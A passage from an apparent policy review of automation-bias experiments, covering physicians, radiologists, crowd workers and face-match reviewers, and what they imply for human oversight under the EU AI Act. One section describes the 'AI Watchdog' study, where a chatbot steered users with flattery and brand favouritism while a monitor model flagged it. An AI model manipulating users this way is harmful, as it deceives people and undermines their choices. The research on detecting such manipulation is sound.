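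Warnings may have less effect when people see them every day. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers in medicine, finance and AI, notes that the same standard text often appears under many different AI answers. Readers may also take phrases like "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more. This is a hypothesis, but it fits Skitka's finding that a constant "Verify" on the screen made no difference.

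These studies are hard to compare partly because they measure different things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. A warning could easily make the recruiter more sceptical without making her open more CVs, and the applicants benefit only if she opens more. Effort also seems to matter a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Training could conceivably change people's attitudes, but the extra work depends on the software and the time the employer allows.

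### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Most of these warnings took minutes, but a trial in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave each doctor 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, as reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The doctors could consult their usual references and, if they chose, advice from ChatGPT-4o.

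The researchers assigned the doctors at random to two groups of 22. One group received the chatbot's advice unchanged. For the other group, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six patients. Three doctors then scored the diagnoses without knowing which group each answer came from. Under the registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), by Akhtar and colleagues, participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each of them, the final choice and the proposed next steps.

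Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and doctors given flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the final choice of diagnosis, the scores were 90.5 and 76.1 per cent, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, so the difference arose even though some doctors apparently ignored it.

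The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than these figures, because the planned comparison covered all six patients and everyone received sound advice on three of them. If the flawed-advice group did just as well on those three, its entire unadjusted loss of 11.6 points comes from the other three, where the gap would be about 23 points.

Some of the gap may not be automation bias, because the comparison group had good advice on every patient, and good advice raises scores. Suppose a doctor scores 75 per cent on a hard case unaided and 90 per cent with correct advice. If she gets wrong advice, recognises the error and works the case out for herself, she still scores 75 per cent, 15 points below a colleague with correct advice. A third group with no advice would have separated the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

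The trial also does not show that the course was useless, because there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points as well, or 30. The trial does show that doctors remained vulnerable to plausible errors after 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation, even though use of the chatbot was optional. A retail chain that sends its recruiter on a half-day course has little reason to expect better results. Qazi's group has since run a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors that tests a behavioural nudge instead of more training.

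### Students, crowd workers and professionals

All this evidence comes from simulations, and many of the participants had no stake in the result, so it may exaggerate the problem. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies in which people made decisions with the help of AI, and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not.

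They then looked at who took part. Five of the studies that found the bias used crowd workers, whom researchers recruit online and pay by the task, for work such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave unfamiliar work to people with medical knowledge. Three tested experts on a task like their own and found much weaker evidence of the bias. (These add up to ten studies, not nine, so the count is slightly inexact.) All four studies that found no bias tested experts on work that suited them. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the automation bias in the literature comes from participants who had no reason to check the AI carefully.

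This suspicion is reasonable, but the sample is small, and the studies also differed in other ways, such as task difficulty. It may also be less reassuring for Article 14 than it looks. Crowd workers rush because they earn more by finishing sooner. A recruiter with two hours to review 400 CVs also has a reason to rush, so she may behave more like a crowd worker than like an expert in an unhurried study.

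Some experts also do badly at tasks in their own field. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

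| Experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. But even the most experienced were wrong on more than half of these cases, although they normally rated such cases correctly. The result may not carry over to a hospital, because the experiment did not use a real AI product and almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

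A smaller simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases and also found a benefit from seniority. Residents at the higher level of training had about one-eleventh the odds of showing automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), though an estimate that extreme from 20 people is likely to shrink in a larger study. In both experiments, the protection came from skill in the job rather than knowledge of automation bias. For the retail chain, this suggests that "competence" in Article 26(2) may matter more than a course about AI.

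*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of trained and untrained people. It tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Whether the recommendation was correct was random.

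In the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 8.3 per cent of cases and the public in 18.2 per cent, according to the study's statistical model, which uses only rounds with wrong advice. The study also reports rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these appear to be shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The study counts 1,592 rounds, close to the 1,560 expected from 702 people playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions. Since half of the AI advice was wrong, the share of wrong advice that people followed should be about twice the reported rates.

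Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, and conclude that the cadets' training did not reduce their distrust of algorithms. This conclusion is doubtful because, if the figure is a share of all rounds and only half of them had correct advice, people would have rejected that advice nine times out of ten. The count probably includes participants who had already given the correct answer and so had nothing to change.

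The cadets' advantage could come from their training, since West Point teaches all of them about AI and responsible use of technology. But people were not assigned to West Point at random, so other explanations are possible. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft, with 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds against 52 per cent for the public, and people who know the answer have less need to follow advice. They also answered in 2025, three years after the public. The gap between cadets and the public remained after adjusting for practice scores and for knowledge and experience of AI, and neither factor predicted who followed wrong advice. So if the academy does protect its cadets against wrong advice, general knowledge of AI does not seem to be the reason.

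The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), but the description made almost no difference to the public. At least some overseers therefore use information about a system's reliability, which Article 14(4)(a) requires providers to make understandable. The experiment could not test omission errors, because participants always gave their own answer first.

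Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowd workers on tutoring decisions. In three of the conditions with AI suggestions, the tutors were more likely than the crowd workers to give a wrong answer when the AI was right. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors were not simply worse at the task. The difference was also not significant when the AI gave written reasons without highlighting, but it was significant when the AI gave both. If a chain relies on experienced recruiters to resist the software, they may therefore also reject some of its correct scores, and a course that warns them only about trusting it too much could make this worse.

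## Experiments on interface and workflow design

Doctors remained vulnerable to a chatbot's planted errors even after training, so Qazi and colleagues next tried changing what doctors see on the screen. Screen design matters more for Article 14 than any training course, because the provider controls it.

### A reliability rating for each case

In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues reported their second trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a serious error in three of the six recommendations.

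A control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also received a nudge with two parts. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give doctors a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was a numerical accuracy rating for each case, with a traffic light beside it. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the output of three language models from different families.

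Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. The nudged group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the first trial, flawed advice had lowered doctors' scores by 14 points, so the nudge may recover about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the first trial compared flawed advice with sound advice and used an older model. The confidence interval also includes benefits too small to matter much.

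The trial tested the nudge's traffic light and benchmark figure together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light probably did more, since the benchmark figure is the same for every case and gives a doctor no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. Skitka's "Verify" label, which also stayed the same throughout, made no significant difference.

### When the rating is wrong

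The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they do not show how doctors performed when a wrong recommendation had a green light. AI models also produce the rating, and people can over-rely on it as they do on the advice.

Suppose the hiring software misjudges 20 of the 400 applicants, and the recruiter, working without a rating, catches eight of these mistakes. The vendor then adds a traffic light. She now studies the CVs marked red and catches 90 per cent of the mistakes among them, but she relaxes over the green ones and catches only 10 per cent there. If the light marks a share *s* of the mistakes red, she catches

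20 × (0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*)) = 2 + 16*s*

She catches about 15 of the 20 mistakes with a light that marks 80 per cent of them, but only about seven with one that marks 30 per cent, which is fewer than she caught without a light. In this example, a light that marks less than 37.5 per cent of the mistakes is worse than none, and she can't tell from her screen whether hers does.

Ratings may also work better in experiments than in use. The doctors' trial used errors that researchers had written into the advice, which the three rating models were not especially likely to share. A chatbot's own mistakes may come from gaps in the published evidence that the rating models also learned from, so they may share those mistakes. The same problem arises when two reviewers compare the same two lookalike faces. Choosing models from different families should reduce the overlap, but a vendor would have to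 test its rating on the system's natural errors to know by how much. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that reliable uncertainty estimates remain harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems.

In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery, brand favouritism and similar tricks to steer them. A second AI model monitored the conversation and, in some groups, displayed a warning when it detected manipulation. This monitor agreed with the experimenters' script 92 per cent of the time on the messages used to select it, but only about 80 per cent of the time during the experiment.

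Participants who received a warning at the moment of manipulation followed 53.7 per cent of the steered recommendations, compared with 71.7 per cent in the control group. Yet the warned group reported no greater awareness of manipulation than the others. Groups briefed beforehand flagged more of the manipulative messages but did not follow significantly fewer recommendations. Because each group had 30 people and no real money was at stake, only the main result is at all secure.

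Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. If a timely warning can change what people do without making them more aware of that bias, a provider that measures only awareness could discard its best design.

### Deciding before seeing the output

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can go on. Doctors have long used versions of it, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applies the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were right 75 per cent of the time.

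Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a note on how confident the AI was. Others worked with one of three forcing designs:

- They made their own decision first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The table shows the results for picking the right ingredient to remove.

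| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, people followed wrong suggestions a quarter less often. This recovered a little under half of the performance lost to the wrong advice, and people without any AI still did far better on these questions. Forcing had no significant effect on how often people copied the AI's whole wrong answer, including the replacement ingredient (26 per cent with forcing, 30 per cent without). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

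Forcing brought essentially no gain across all questions, raising the overall score by one point. People with forcing did 19 points better on the quarter of questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, which alone should have raised their overall score by almost five points. A rough calculation from the adjusted averages suggests that, when the AI was right, they answered correctly about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw the suggestion at once. Forcing may therefore also have made people reject some good advice.

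People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones. When the advice was wrong, they tended to perform worse with the designs they liked and trusted most, so a vendor that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction may choose the wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing improved the full decision more for people who enjoy mental effort than for those who do not, but that both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient to remove.

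The main drawback is the extra time. A 30-second delay on each of 400 CVs adds three hours and 20 minutes. If the recruiter needs two minutes to judge a CV herself, deciding before she sees the score takes more than 13 hours, and the chain bought the software to avoid that work. The chain could use the step only for a random sample or for applicants near the cut-off, but she would still accept the other scores unexamined.

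Later tests were less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task an AI system supplied a plan and a draft, and three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

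According to the abstract, the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". Participants who answered it accepted fewer faulty plans than those who answered the what-if question, but no group differed significantly from the control group. After the researchers adjusted for individual differences and tasks, those who answered the question about assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although it had the worst results.

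Other forcing steps also had disappointing results. In *AI Watchdog*, people who had to write a reply to each warning did not resist significantly better than the control group, although the warning alone had worked. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing failed to reduce the effect of biased AI advice about mental health emergencies. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), writing their own response before seeing the AI's did not protect the quality of participants' work from the AI's errors, and they relied on the AI more when they did not have to write first. Participants found the step tiring, and the researchers suspect that they compensated by relying more on the AI when the step was removed. A chain that makes its recruiter decide before seeing the AI's recommendation in the morning, but not after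 lunch, could see a similar increase in reliance in the afternoon.

The evidence therefore supports forcing as a modest protection in short tasks with a clear answer. One plausible reason is that a person who has already chosen rice notices when the AI suggests beans. The questions about plans had no right or wrong answers, so people could answer them with any click. For hiring, the most promising version is probably to have recruiters record their own verdict before they see the score, though none of these experiments tested that with CVs.

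### Explanations

Article 14(4)(c) requires the provider to enable the people overseeing a system to interpret its output correctly, and explanations are the obvious way to do this. Their effect on over-reliance depends on whether people use them to check the output.

Buçinca's simulated AI made its mistakes by failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the picture could find the error. People still followed about two-thirds of these wrong suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely study each explanation, and instead treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent. This would make a persuasive explanation worse than none, but their experiment cannot test that directly because everyone who saw the AI's suggestions also saw explanations.

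Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the AI's output easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), cited in *AI Watchdog*, found this in five studies with 731 people. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. A note such as "experience: 22 of 30 points" saves the recruiter no effort, because she would have to read the whole CV to dispute it. She can check "No licence found" in seconds if the note links to the qualifications section of the CV.

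This approach works for facts stated in the text. But a hiring score is also a prediction of how someone will perform, which no passage in a CV can confirm. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies that found automation bias used predictive tasks, which are harder and may make the bias worse.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe one approach that adapts explanations to the AI's confidence. It explains the alternatives when the AI is unsure and only the top answer when it is confident. This directs attention well only if the AI's confidence is accurate, a weakness it shares with the traffic light. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which misleading explanations worsened people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

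### Accept and reject buttons

The main experiment by Beck and colleagues, the annotation experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, varied how much work it took to disagree with a suggestion. The 2,784 participants judged whether greenhouse gas figures, presented as coming from an AI system, matched tables from company reports. To reject a figure, half of the participants only had to click "incorrect", while the other half also had to enter the right value. The researchers scored seven tables per person, and the suggestion was wrong in four of them.

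People who had to enter the correct value missed more errors, as the safety report says, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison (68 against 66 per cent), but the statistical models showed no difference. The extra work therefore did not make people less accurate overall, but it did make them more likely to accept the figure on the screen, which helps when that figure is correct.

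Many review screens make it quicker to accept a score than to reject it. Suppose a recruiter can accept a score with one click but needs a minute to fill in a form to reject it. If she has two hours for 400 CVs, she has 18 seconds for each, so one rejection uses up the time for more than three applicants. She then has a good reason to reject only the scores that are badly wrong, so a low override rate would be weak evidence that she agreed with the rest.

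The vendor could remove the form, but the chain would lose its record of why she disagreed. Requiring a reason for every decision would take 100 minutes at 15 seconds each. A quicker compromise is to ask for reasons on all rejections and a random sample of acceptances, so that she cannot count on avoiding the form by agreeing. Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the work, with one group judging whether each suggestion is right and another correcting those flagged as wrong. This makes rejecting as quick as accepting, but it takes a second person's time.

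A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was small and hard to win. Making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong also had no effect. The safety report states that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, and several experiments on automation failures support this, but ten short screens may be too few for this to happen.

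Reviewers caught 82 per cent of errors with mistyped digits and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Better interface controls cannot help reviewers who do not recognise that an answer is wrong.

### Time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which made natural errors. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

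On average, the experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI. Without a countdown, they were off by 13.6 percentage points when the experts worked alone and 11.7 points with the AI. With the countdown, they were off by 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 67 of the 560 readings with AI, experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold, going from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. Those 38 switches are 7 per cent of all readings, but the share must be higher among readings in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. Some switches may not reflect automation bias, because experts may change their minds when they look again at an image close to the threshold, and the study did not test this by having anyone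 repeat the task without AI.

Experts made 19 harmful switches under time pressure and 19 without it. Their final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases this difference could be chance. There is stronger evidence that experts moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a small but statistically significant increase.

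A countdown only mildly reproduces the time pressure of real work, where pathologists usually have a backlog of cases and a recruiter may have 400 CVs to read. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI grader's marks on 82 student answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the grader was weak and to concentrate on borderline marks. A vendor could support that with a list of known weaknesses and a filter for close cases, though confident mistakes far from the cut-off would then get less attention.

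### Rejecting good advice

Any design that makes people more suspicious can lead to overcorrection. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that algorithm aversion, the distrust of a machine's advice, grows after people see an algorithm make a mistake. One of their own tables gives an example of overcorrection in which 79 per cent of participants rejected a correct figure from the AI. Only someone who knew two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity could tell that it was correct.

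Experiments tend to understate the harm of distrusting AI, because the AI in them is wrong so often that suspicion is useful. It was wrong in a quarter of Buçinca's questions, half of the doctors' cases and four of Beck's seven tables. In the annotation experiment, people with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate, although they also overcorrected more.

A sceptical reviewer might reject 80 per cent of wrong suggestions and 30 per cent of right ones, while a trusting reviewer rejects 60 and 20 per cent. With Beck's mix of right and wrong suggestions, the sceptic handles 76 per cent correctly and the trusting reviewer 69 per cent. But the software has misjudged only 20 of the 400 CVs. On these, the sceptic catches 16 mistakes but overrules 114 correct scores, and gets 282 right. The trusting reviewer catches 12, overrules 76 and gets 316 right. The sceptic therefore does better in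 the laboratory but worse at work, unless missing a mistake does much more harm than overruling a correct score.

A vendor testing its interface should use something close to the real error rate, or at least report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately so that customers can work out the result for their own error rate. Tests at real error rates are expensive because, at 5 per cent, a recruiter must review about 400 CVs to encounter 20 errors. When errors are rare, measures that direct suspicion at particular cases, such as a reliable traffic-light indicator, are also preferable to measures that raise suspicion everywhere.

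### Discriminatory recommendations

All of these designs assume that overseers would reject a bad output if they noticed it. The Joint Research Centre study that the EDPS cites makes this less certain, because its overseers followed fair and discriminatory recommendations equally often. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the full experiment, with participants recruited in Italy and Germany, and the interviews and workshops that accompanied it.

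The EU Policy Lab, the Commission team behind the study, also reported in an early account (2024) that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. People who disregard fair and unfair advice alike are using their own judgement, which may discriminate, so the problem was not simply automation bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025) later reported that fair recommendations reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. On this evidence, correcting the system did more to reduce discrimination than relying on the overseer to notice it.

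An interface that shows a recruiter one applicant at a time can do little to reveal unfair scoring. A woman with a score of 61 and a man with a score of 64 look like two ordinary applicants, and unfairness becomes visible only across many such pairs. The provider could display the selection rate for each group, but as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the recruiter may not share the provider's idea of fairness, so there is no agreed standard for the interface to show.

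### What the provider can build and what the deployer must add

Most of these measures require action from both the vendor and the employer. The table separates what a vendor can build into its software from what only the employer controls.

| Measure | Provider can build in | Only the deployer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for each case | The rating, tested on the system's natural errors | Time to open the CVs marked red |
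| Deciding first | A screen that hides the score until the recruiter enters her verdict | Enough hours to read the CVs |
| Explanations | Links from each claim to the evidence in the CV | Staff who can judge that evidence |
| Equal effort to accept and reject | Buttons and forms that take the same time | Managers who do not penalise rejections |
| Less time pressure | A display of the time spent per case | The deadline and the number of cases |
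| Control of discrimination | Fairer recommendations and selection rates by group | A policy on unfair gaps and the authority to act on them |

The vendor can still influence the deployer's column through its instructions for use, which the chain must follow. If the vendor tested its screen with recruiters who had two minutes per CV, it could state two minutes as a condition for effective oversight, and the chain would then have trouble defending an afternoon of 18-second reviews. But the vendor has a commercial reason to leave the minimum out, because a rival product without one will look cheaper to run.

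## Experiments on adding a second checker

Instead of redesigning the screen, a company can add a second checker, which Article 14(5) requires for remote biometric identification. Pairs in Skitka's cockpit experiment made as many errors as people working alone, but she did not record how carefully each person checked. Later experimenters, most of them at the Technische Universität Berlin, did record this.

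### Two people monitoring one machine

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, changed the coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of the reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure. Some worked alone. Others believed that a crewmate at the next workstation was monitoring the same diagnoses and that the experimenters would evaluate only their joint result.

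People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of 144 diagnoses, and people with a crewmate each checked 85. Two crewmates together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both had checked as often as the solo participants, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137. The second person therefore added only about half as much coverage as they could have. The automation never failed in this experiment, so it measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

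In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Dietlind Cymek tested whether two people monitoring automation catch more failures than one. In two experiments, people who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the combined results of two partners were no better than those of one person. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each checked about as much as a solo participant, and together they caught more failures than one person.

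This work built on an experiment by Domeinski and colleagues (2007). According to Cymek and colleagues, participants in that experiment who believed they had a crewmate checked less and had a higher risk of omission errors, but the experiment did not compare a pair's combined result with one person's. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found the same loss of effort among 46 participants, and the loss was smaller when participants expected individual feedback.

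### Social loafing

The lost effort in these experiments is called social loafing, the risk that Skitka considered for her pairs. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, traces the idea to Ringelmann's 1913 report on people pulling a rope. Pairs fell 7 per cent short of their combined strength, and groups of eight 51 per cent short. Poor coordination could explain some of this, but in a later experiment people pulled less hard when they wrongly believed that others were pulling with them.

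One influential explanation of loafing is that people make an effort to the extent that they expect it to affect a result they care about. They therefore loaf more when nobody can tell who did what, when a partner seems very capable, or when their work duplicates someone else's. Having a partner can also make people work harder. Bertović describes a study by Marold (2011) in which participants monitored automation with an imaginary partner. They worked less when they believed the partner was motivated, and harder when they believed the partner might loaf.

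Loafing can also make two people's mistakes coincide. Suppose the stadium's control-room operator wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false alerts. Her colleague is just as good at comparing faces, but he studies only 60 per cent of the alerts and copies her answer on the rest. He still wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false alerts overall, because the answers he copies are wrong just as often, so comparing the two reviewers' error rates would not reveal the copying. But when she wrongly confirms an alert, he does the same 58 per cent of the time (the 40 per cent he copies, plus 30 per cent of the other 60). Of 1,000 false alerts, 174 get past both of them, compared with 90 if he had studied every one. The correlation between their mistakes is 0.4, the same as the share of answers he copies.

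A second checker who cannot see the operator's answer cannot copy it, but can still copy the machine's. In the chemical plant, anyone who skipped a check accepted the automated diagnosis, so two people who skipped the same check would have accepted the same mistake.

### Checking after someone else

Crewmates in the chemical plant worked at the same time, whereas a second reviewer of a face match will often start after the first has finished. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied this kind of sequential checking with a routine error-checking task. People who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not.

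The main question for Article 14(5) is whether the second person should see the first person's answer. Cymek (2024) tested both arrangements in a simulated breast screening task, reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which appeared in one image in ten, and had to ignore the letter F. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

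In one experiment, with 60 people, the second inspectors worked blind. In the other, with 57, they saw marks that seemed to come from the first inspector but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were all correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, although nine targets remained. The table shows the share of targets that people found. For the open check, it covers only those last nine targets.

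| | Blind second check | Open second check |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 40% | 36% |
| First inspector | 50% | 44% |
| Second inspector | 46% | 34% |
| Both inspectors combined | 71% | 67% |

Two people clearly found more than one person working alone did under both arrangements. In the blind experiment, neither inspector loafed, although both knew that someone else was doing the same work. In the open experiment, second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors spent 8.9. But the second inspectors did not do significantly worse than people working alone, so Cymek found neither arrangement clearly better.

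This comparison favours open checks more than it appears to. The scripted colleague never marked a harmless spot, so nobody had to decide whether to remove a wrong mark, as a reviewer must when a colleague has confirmed a false match. Cymek also combined the results of inspectors who had worked separately, so they did not influence each other.

Open checks did worse in an earlier pair of experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022), in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw the ratings of a highly reliable colleague verified much less than people working alone and found fewer defects, while blind checkers did not loaf. Cymek suggests that a higher workload may make loafing worse, although the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways. If that is right, it is risky to let the system's operator be one of the two reviewers,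 as the rule does, because an operator may be watching dozens of cameras while verifying a match.

Second checkers may be less likely to loaf after an unreliable colleague than after one who seems perfect. Bertović asked 84 people, most of them trainees in materials inspection, to look for flaws in scans of copper parts. In one of two experiments, some second inspectors learned that a very experienced colleague had already checked the scans. They did not loaf, probably because they could see that this colleague had found only 66 per cent of the flaws. Inspectors who knew that someone would repeat their work afterwards did not loaf either.

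### Checking after a robot

In most uses of AI, the earlier checker is the machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others believed that an industrial robot had already inspected the boards, and they saw its marks. The robot marked about 95 per cent of the defects correctly but missed five near the end.

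Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working with the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each image, spent about the same time on it and reported that they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that students in the robot group kept moving the mouse over the boards without paying full attention to what they saw. Some of the gap may be due to practice, since the solo group had spent three-quarters of the session finding defects unaided.

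If this explanation is right, a log of how long a reviewer looked at each match would not show whether she was checking it. The stadium company could find out by inserting matches it knows are false. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage, which also makes targets less rare. People often miss things they seldom see, so reviewers may get worse at spotting false matches as the software improves and false matches become rarer.

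### How well people match unfamiliar faces

Reviewers under Article 14(5) have a different task, since they usually compare the faces of strangers. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, note that average accuracy in laboratory tests is often between 60 and 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, even with good photographs side by side and no time limit.

Training seems to help only a little. Courses lasting hours or days improve accuracy by around 6 per cent or not at all. Some highly trained professionals outperform novices under certain conditions, but professional experience does not guarantee skill, and some people without training are exceptionally good. This suggests that "competence" under Article 14(5) should be judged more by a reviewer's test results than by her job title or course certificates.

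Carragher and Hancock had people judge 80 pairs of faces on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". In one of their two experiments, 83 people did this three times, about a week apart. The researchers then averaged the ratings of people who had never spoken to each other.

| | One person | Two people, averaged | Three people, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 80.0% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
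| Different people judged to be the same | 22.7% | 18.5% | 15.2% |
| Same person judged to be different | 17.3% | 13.0% | 7.7% |

A second opinion helps, but it does not come close to eliminating errors. Carragher and Hancock review earlier studies of pairs who worked together, which found gains similar in size to those from averaging, so the benefit does not seem to depend on discussion. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes work by Dowsett and Burton, who had an experimenter present in some solo sessions to test whether pairs do better only because of social pressure.

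Averaging three ratings from the same person also helped, though less, giving 83.9 per cent correct. This works because people are not very consistent. In the other experiment, 113 people judged all 80 pairs three times in one sitting and changed their verdict at least once on 36 per cent of the pairs that showed different people. A single confirmation may therefore depend partly on when the reviewer gave it.

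They also became more likely to mistake different people for the same person during that sitting, which lasted 23 minutes on average. They made this mistake with 21 per cent of the pairs of different people in the first round and 31 per cent in the third. Seeing the same pictures again may have contributed, but people also tend to answer "same" more often the longer they work on such a task. A reviewer may therefore be more likely to misidentify innocent people at the end of a shift.

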